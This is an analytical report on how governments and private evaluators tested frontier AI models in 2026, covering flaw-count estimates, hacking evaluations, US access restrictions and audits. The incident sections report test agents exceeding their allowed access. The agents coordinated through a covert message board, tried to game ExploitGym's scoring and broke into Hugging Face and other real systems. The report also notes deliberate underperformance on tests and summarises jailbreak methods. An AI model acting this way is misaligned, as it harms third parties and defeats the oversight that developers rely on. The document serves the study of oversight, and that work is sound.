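Together, the two teams have found 45 different flaws, five of them new to the company. About 15 remain undiscovered, but that estimate changes a great deal with the number of flaws that both teams found.

| Flaws both teams found | New flaws from the government | Estimated total | Estimated number still unfound |
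|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 70 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| 14 | 1 | about 43 | about 2 |

The last row is the most reassuring of the three results. Two separate searches found nearly the same flaws, which is what we would expect if there were few others to find. The result would look like a failure if we judged the government only by its new findings, because 15 discoveries gave the company just one flaw to fix.

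These estimates are rough because the numbers are small. With a standard margin of error, the total in the middle row could be anywhere from the 45 flaws already found to about 75, so as many as 30 could remain. In the last row, up to six might remain. A company deciding whether to release a model should pay attention to the upper figures, especially if one remaining flaw could do serious harm.

### When overlap is misleading

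Two searches are independent only if the teams work separately and the flaws the company missed are as easy for the government to find as the ones the company found. The second condition rarely holds.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and both teams use methods that can reveal only the same 50. The company finds 40 and the government finds 15. On average, the company will have found 12 of the government's 15, because it found four-fifths of the flaws that either team can find. The formula gives a total of 40 × 15 / 12 = 50 flaws. The teams would think they had together found 43 of 50, when the system had another 50 that neither team's methods could reveal.

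Shared tests make this more likely. UK AISI developed its advanced hacking challenges with two security firms, one of which, Irregular, also supplies tests to the AI companies. This is a sensible way to get good tests, but any mistaken assumption Irregular makes about how attackers work could end up in both the government's and the companies' tests. Public tests have the same problem. Epoch AI assumed, based on an estimate from ExploitGym's developers, that a model could fully exploit only about 65% of the flaws in that test. If that is right, a model with perfect hacking skills would score about 65%, and every team that tested it would get the same misleadingly low score.

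Anthropic's hired red-teamers have also shared tasks. In July 2026, all three organisations tested Claude Opus 5 using Anthropic's own set of example tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on them and completed one, while 10a Labs and Gray Swan completed none. Using the same tasks makes it easier to compare testers and successive models. It also makes three failures to break the safeguards weaker evidence than if each organisation had chosen its own targets. For Fable 5.1, two of the organisations reused the tasks, but Gray Swan created its own.

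A company can also make its internal tests more independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using AI attackers to write jailbreaks for testing the model. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which helps show whether the model resists jailbreaks in general or only those it was trained on. This provides some of the benefit of a second team with little extra effort, though the same company still chose both attackers.

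A model that suspects it is being tested may also mislead both company and government testers, so that they miss the same problems. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when told to do so.

It can also be hard to agree on what counts as a flaw. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks in Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that in one case the model had only found and patched a vulnerability, which its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into harmless-looking requests that were each allowed. Four of these ended in a working attack, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. The number of flaws could therefore be 11, four or none, depending on the definition. Jailbreaks also have endless variations, so it may not make sense to ask how many remain. The method works better for ordinary software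 bugs, which are easier to tell apart.

Giving testers a list of known flaws deliberately removes the overlap. If the government skips everything on the company's list, the two teams will find no flaws in common, and the formula will require dividing by zero. Someone who didn't know about the list might conclude that countless flaws remained. Anthropic's approach is still good for finding as many new flaws as possible in a few weeks, but it gives up the evidence about how many remain.

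A company could get some of both by leaving a random part of the list out. Suppose it knows of 40 flaws, tells the government about 30 and withholds the other ten. It would have to choose the ten from flaws it could safely leave unfixed during the test, or give the government an older version to attack. If the government rediscovers four of the ten, it is probably finding about 40% of the flaws. If it also finds 12 that the company didn't know about, the company had missed about 30, and about 18 are still unfound. This estimate also assumes that the missed flaws are as easy to find as the known ones. They are probably harder to find, which would make the real number higher. The drawback is that the government spends time rediscovering four flaws that the company could have told it about.

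## What does outside confirmation of a company's results change?

A government test can be useful even when it finds nothing the company missed, because people have good reason to doubt what a company reports about its own product.

A company can gain by understating a danger, because a high rating may mean extra safeguards, a later launch and closer government attention. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability on the company's scale. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but didn't produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026). The rating may well have been right, but OpenAI had written the scale and run the tests, and a higher rating could have cost it money.

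A company can also gain by exaggerating, since, as Leicht pointed out, an alarming test result also advertises how capable the model is.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is a big advance in hacking. They expect the company to announce a big advance nine times out of ten if it is real, and five times out of ten if it isn't. The announcement should raise their estimate only to about 44%. Now suppose an outside tester would report a big advance eight times out of ten if it is real, and one time out of ten if it isn't. If the tester agrees with the company, the estimate should rise to about 86%, even though the company has learned nothing new. This assumes that the tester's mistakes are unrelated to the company's, which may not be true if they use the same tests.

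### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described "a leap" in the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. It considered the model so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, as part of Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million that aims to secure important software. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating.

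UK AISI tested the model on hacking challenges, each of which tests a particular skill, and on "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. The simulation is harder because the model has to plan, remember what it has found and use one break-in to reach the next computer.

UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes UK AISI's later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before.

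| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. OpenAI's system card had reported only one success in ten for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, which is another reason not to rank models by small differences in this table.

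UK AISI's conclusion was more cautious than Anthropic's announcement. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but it couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and lacked common security tools. UK AISI also gave the model network access at the start and didn't penalize it for setting off alarms.

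The test may also have understated the model's abilities. UK AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and the results were still improving when the budget ran out. An attacker with more money could let the model run longer.

### What the outside results settled

By June, there were enough outside results to check Anthropic's claim in more detail. Epoch AI split it into two claims, that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities and that it was much better at exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, including UK AISI's, and found strong evidence that the model was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities.

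Besides the mix-up over the early version of the model, some sceptics had relied on tests that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly aced, which hid the difference between them. UK AISI helped settle the argument by testing the version Anthropic gave its partners, on tasks hard enough to separate the models.

The claim about finding vulnerabilities was harder to check. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so organisations may have found more flaws because they were looking harder. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thought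 Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

UK AISI therefore made half of Anthropic's claim much more believable, but the other half remained uncertain. Epoch AI also used results from private testers and from the companies themselves, so the added confidence didn't come from UK AISI alone.

Private testing also supported UK AISI's broader finding about the speed of progress. UK AISI estimates how long a hacking task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for general software work implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two organisations used different tasks, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

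UK AISI could not measure Mythos Preview's ability well with this method because the model completed all six of the institute's longest tasks every time.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

UK AISI couldn't say in April whether AI models could break into well-defended systems. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company with its own security team, though nobody had told them to.

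OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, the test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The models ran as thousands of separate AI agents, which were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. Some found a way to leave messages for other agents. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

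OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the breach. By then someone had notified the FBI, according to Reuters sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

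OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the private firm whose test environment it was using. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the break-ins, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach.

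These incidents show more about how the companies ran their tests than about how well they measured hacking ability. OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the attack. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within about a day of starting to look. Both companies paid too little attention to what their models were doing outside the test because they were so focused on measuring what the models could do in it.

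Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is true of Anthropic's but less true of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the attack.

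### Who investigated?

OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike. The METR and Redwood investigators took no payment from OpenAI for their assessment. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so they didn't investigate the earlier incidents during training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Checking OpenAI's response was also outside their remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said it hadn't, except where they noted otherwise.

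Two members of the House Homeland Security Committee, one from each party, requested a briefing on why OpenAI hadn't noticed sooner, according to the committee's Democrats. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. Senator Josh Hawley opened another in September and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). None of these officials had the technical access that METR and Redwood had, and OpenAI did not name CAISI or UK AISI among the outside investigators.

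### Would government testing have caught the incidents?

According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte said that the Hugging Face attack underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission" and was a reason to give CAISI more resources. But more testing of the usual kind probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack, so the model might never have reached a government for pre-deployment testing. If it had, a government team would normally have tested it on government computers. The team could have learned that the model was skilled at hacking, but not that OpenAI's test environment had a security hole or that the monitors were off.

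Spot checks of Anthropic's test records would probably have missed the runs in which Claude broke into a real system, because there were only six among 141,006. Auditors who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have needed about 55,000. Automated searches can cover that many, but the auditors would need access to all the records and would have to know what to look for.

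UK AISI's experience is the best reason to doubt that a government would have done better. In late July, agents took unauthorised actions during its tests, in which UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. Its *Incident Report* concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. Its general security system eventually detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

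It had also started four days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. UK AISI acknowledged that it hadn't reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Some of its tasks were also set up wrongly, so the agents believed they couldn't solve them without breaking the rules. OpenAI had a similar problem. 93% of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any of its models.

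Still, a government test might have given an earlier warning about how the models behave. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If UK AISI had run the same test in the spring on the models available then, and watched closely, it might have seen similar behaviour and warned the companies to check their own tests. Finding the faults in the companies' systems would have required someone to inspect those systems, and neither government had inspectors in place to do that.

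### Advice to the people who have to defend networks

In Britain, first-hand results mainly lead to advice. UK AISI shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, which tells businesses how to protect themselves. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI urged organisations to install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep detailed logs. It also pointed them to the centre's Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers basic security.

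None of this advice was new, and hospitals could still ignore it after Mythos Preview. The tests made it more urgent by giving officials direct evidence that AI could attack a poorly defended network without human help, so they didn't have to repeat a company's marketing claims. The tests also helped to show which defences mattered. UK AISI's results supported fixing basic weaknesses, but its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests couldn't measure how much protection a good security team would provide.

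### What Executive Order 14409 does

The United States tried to connect testing more directly to release decisions with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave national security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to develop the classified hacking benchmark and set its threshold. A model that the NSA's director places above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The definition depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking wouldn't be covered.

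Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" that get the model after the government's own window of up to 30 days. One aim of the order is to let organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use these models to strengthen their defences.

The order is looser than the 30-day review before public release that people often describe. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer five. The period also ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming.

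Secrecy makes the hacking test harder for companies to train for, but it also gives outsiders less reason to believe the results. If the NSA announces that a model is below the threshold, outsiders have to trust the NSA much as they would otherwise have to trust the company. The administration also did not publish the resulting framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in August in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

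The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the definition was too narrow or the review was too short. Companies soon had reason to question how voluntary the scheme was.

### Why the US restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against misuse, went to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

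Officials used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Executive Order 14409 didn't prevent this. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but it leaves departments' existing powers under other laws in place.

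Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials hadn't objected, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

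The restrictions followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon gave officials a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Anthropic source. Anthropic didn't withdraw them, and the letter arrived that evening.

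According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the researchers' findings.

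Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, so this was a good opportunity for a government evaluator to check. According to the entertainment site We Got This Covered, a senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. If so, a government test contributed to the decision. But confirming that a jailbreak works doesn't show how much danger it adds. To measure that, testers also need to try the same tasks on other models. Government evaluators are well placed to do this because they test models from several companies, but officials haven't published any such comparison.

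A senior official gave Fox Business a different explanation for the restrictions, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns had led to them and that the company could have avoided them by taking the problem more seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details at first and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Whoever was right, in the officials' own account the decision depended on trust in the company as well as on the jailbreak.

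Tests of hacking ability probably influenced officials indirectly. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the standard set by Mythos. Officials might have ignored the same jailbreak in a weaker model. The evidence suggests that capability tests made officials nervous about Mythos, Amazon's report prompted them to act, and the dispute with Anthropic made them act harshly.

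Testing had a clearer role in ending the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. If CAISI considered even the old safeguards that strong, its findings support lifting the restrictions but make it less clear why they were needed.

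Anthropic promised more government testing as part of its response. It offered government testers computing power for their research, staff to work alongside them, and earlier access to models that significantly advance hacking or other security-related abilities.

### Why GPT-5.6 had to wait

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a less dramatic version of the same process. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to release it only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, though it said it would have preferred a normal release. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

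CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI the green light, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet eight days earlier, after the Fable 5 restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

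The government asked for the limited release before CAISI had finished its extra tests, so those tests can't have prompted the request. They may have made officials comfortable with the wider release. But CAISI's results aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have delayed it further.

The government's treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 makes it even less likely that jailbreak tests alone determined its decisions. No tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its release, but the government forced the model off the market for almost three weeks over a narrow jailbreak. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI released it with the administration's apparent approval.

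Officials seem to have thought Mythos 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 if someone got past its safeguards. OpenAI had also worked to block each jailbreak UK AISI reported, and had cooperated when asked to limit the release. These could be good reasons to treat the companies differently, but other companies can't learn what to do from them unless officials explain how they weighed them.

### Advising without the power to block

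UK AISI can't delay a release the way the Commerce Department did, because it has no legal power to do so. It can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, warn ministers and publish what it finds. UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but OpenAI still decided whether to launch.

Britain also depends on American decisions about access. The June restrictions applied to every foreign national, which would have included UK AISI's British staff, even though UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

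Companies may be more willing to share information with an evaluator that can't ban their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI details of weaknesses they already knew about, and they might have been more guarded if each weakness could have led to a ban. But the American case suggests that the threat of a ban can also make companies cooperate. Anthropic offered the US government more access after losing three weeks of sales, and a person familiar with the June restrictions told Axios that companies would now be afraid to cross the White House.

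Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but in June it objected that the government had acted without a transparent legal process or clear technical evidence. In the summer of 2026, a company could pass weeks of government testing and still lose its product in an afternoon because of a phone call from an investor. A transparent process based on clear evidence could make the consequences of a test result predictable.

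## Could private evaluators do the job instead?

Private evaluators did much of the outside testing of AI companies in 2026. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Irregular supplied a hacking test that four rival companies used. If nonprofits and firms can do this well, governments could leave most testing to them and concentrate on work that requires secret information.

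| | Government evaluators | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Can use classified facts in secure buildings | Some staff can get clearance, but not for the most secret material |
| Specialist skill | Weapons scientists and intelligence analysts, as well as red teams | AI agents, jailbreaks, hacking and biology |
| Pay and hiring | UK AISI pays at most £145,000 below its senior leaders | Can set their own pay if they can raise the money |
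| Funding | Taxes | Donations, grants or fees |
| Freedom to publish | Secrecy laws and agreements with companies restrict it | Agreements with companies restrict it |
| Legal powers | UK AISI and CAISI can't compel access, but other departments can restrict a model | None |
| Speed | Days to many months | Days to several months |

METR is about as big as CAISI, the American government's testing office. Gyges (2026) puts METR's staff at about 35 in a hostile newsletter essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* In November 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million, or about half of CAISI's annual budget, for each of its main lines of work in the coming year (METR, 2025). But unlike METR, CAISI can call on NNSA, the NSA and the national laboratories for help.

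Neither private nor government evaluators are consistently faster. METR and Redwood spent six days on their investigation at OpenAI, while NNSA and Anthropic took eighteen months to produce a nuclear filter. These were very different jobs, though, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report did not come out until three months after the date the review covered.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

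In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the dangers of its models. One was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave three main reasons for thinking the risk was low. Its models probably couldn't do serious harm without anyone noticing, they were unlikely to be badly misaligned, and if they were, its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

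METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They started before Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, so they couldn't question staff or search records as METR's embedded team later could.

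Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe in July was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. That reassurance gets weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

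A reader of the public report couldn't have reached that last conclusion, so outsiders learned something new from the review. Anthropic was less likely to learn anything new from it, because reviewers who see only a company's own account can't find a problem the company has overlooked. According to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed in August that a filter for chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, so nobody could have found the gap earlier by reading Anthropic's reports.

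Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it did neither. METR changed some wording after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" in an earlier report on the risk of AI taking over research and development. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed that the risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

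In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk but raised serious doubts about part of the supporting argument. Anthropic may have been right each time, but the best evidence of METR's independence would be a review that rejects a company's main conclusion and that the company lets METR publish.

METR's work also led Anthropic to find a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found the case in a set that their July search for break-ins had missed. The break-in happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest of the other cases. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

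METR didn't find the January break-in, but Anthropic might not have gone back to those records so soon if it hadn't had to prepare them for an outsider. Outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

### Comparing companies without a government

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, compared the safeguards of four leading models from rival companies under identical conditions, without a government's help (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

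FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to send the models several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as hacking or chemical weapons. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
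| Claude Fable 5 | None found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every subject, $24 for hacking alone |

FAR.AI compared four models and found that the cost of bypassing their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Companies usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model, so a customer who reads all four system cards may still not know which model is easiest to misuse. FAR.AI could rank them without classified information, and it mentions no special access. It also named all four models, which UK AISI didn't do when it compared two.

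The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but UK AISI had repeatedly found them. Both results can be right. UK AISI used human experts who could see how the safeguards worked, while FAR.AI's main figures are for low-effort attackers. For some models, skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

The $14,000 is therefore the cost of one search method, and another could be cheaper. The same money would buy more than 100 hours of an expert's time at UK AISI's highest pay rate below its senior leaders.

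FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, based only on defences that some AI companies already use. A model that fails it has a weakness its developer could have fixed with known methods. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use the standard when they buy AI systems, or use the ranking to decide which models most need attention from government testers.

### The case for private auditors

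*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for private evaluators. It calls for auditors with deep access to confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims, and to judge the companies' systems and practices against outside standards.

They argue that openness has limits, because a company has good reasons to keep some details secret and most people couldn't interpret those details anyway. The public can't simply trust the company's own checks, because companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves. Governments could do the work, but they may lack the expertise, staff or speed. Private auditors could examine the secret evidence and publish conclusions, much as accountants do with company finances.

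The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside can use it. The paper came out in January 2026, six months before a model that OpenAI never intended to release attacked Hugging Face.

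Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much confidence people should have in an audit. They differ from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which describe what a tester gets to see.

| Level | What the auditors can judge | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and a starting point for all frontier AI |
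| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems and procedures, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and whether the company is seriously deceiving them | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review belongs near the bottom of this scale because it relied on a document Anthropic had written. The METR team that now works inside Anthropic could get closer to AAL-2. A suspicious foreign government would want assurance that the company hasn't hidden anything important, and nobody can offer that yet.

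An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions under which their findings hold, and to withdraw the findings automatically when those conditions change. This would improve on a system card that stays online unchanged after the company has updated the safeguards.

Staff at METR and Apollo Research are among the paper's more than forty authors, and their organisations could benefit if companies had to hire auditors. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but its rules would also require these organisations to disclose their financial ties and their staff to wait before moving to or from an AI company.

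### Publishing the evidence

A more basic objection is that there may not be much to audit yet. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. An accountant can check a sales figure, but there is no settled method for checking whether a model would try to escape human control.

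Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by testing their own ideas and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. AI companies could then learn from one another's methods, and scientists with nothing to gain from faster AI development could join in. Readers could also use the evidence to judge the evaluators, since weak work would be easier to spot. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

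Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its AI research show how difficult this is. The company reasonably wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement where it mattered most.

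The terms for METR's embedded team are better on paper. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site that Anthropic can't veto publication and can remove information only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. An evaluator that wants to be able to publish has to settle terms like these before it starts work, because the company has little reason to agree to them once it has seen the evidence.

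### Which tests need a government?

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide which tests to leave to private evaluators. The first step is to identify who is able to develop a test, and the second is to work out who would be most suitable. The paper mentions nine criteria but sets out eight, four about the risk and four about the method of testing.

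The criteria lead to very different conclusions for a test of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon and a test of whether an ordinary jailbreak can get past the model's safeguards.

| Criterion | Nuclear weapon design | Ordinary jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Weapons scientists | Enough to recognise a harmful answer |
| Secrecy and clearance | Needs Restricted Data | Needs few secrets, if any |
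| Urgency | Lower, because bomb material is harder to get than advice | High, because attackers can start on release day |
| Incentives to prevent harm | A public body should lead because a mistake could be catastrophic | The company has a conflict of interest, so outsiders should test too |
| Access to the model | A helpful-only version | The public product, though more access makes the search faster |
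| Cost of developing the test | High, for secure computers and cleared staff | Low for known attacks, higher for new ones |
| Expertise in the method | Getting full answers from a model | Skilled red-teaming |
| Ease of checking the test | Only people with clearance can check the answers | Anyone with access can repeat the attack |

The nuclear test clearly belongs with a government. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some people in private industry have security clearances, but that private firms find it difficult to develop tests with classified material on a large scale, and impossible with the most sensitive material in some areas.

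Several groups have the skills for the jailbreak test, so the choice depends on who would be quickest, who is independent enough, and whether a government could spot a bad test. The last matters most, because a government doesn't need to invent a jailbreak test if it can repeat somebody else's and see whether it works.

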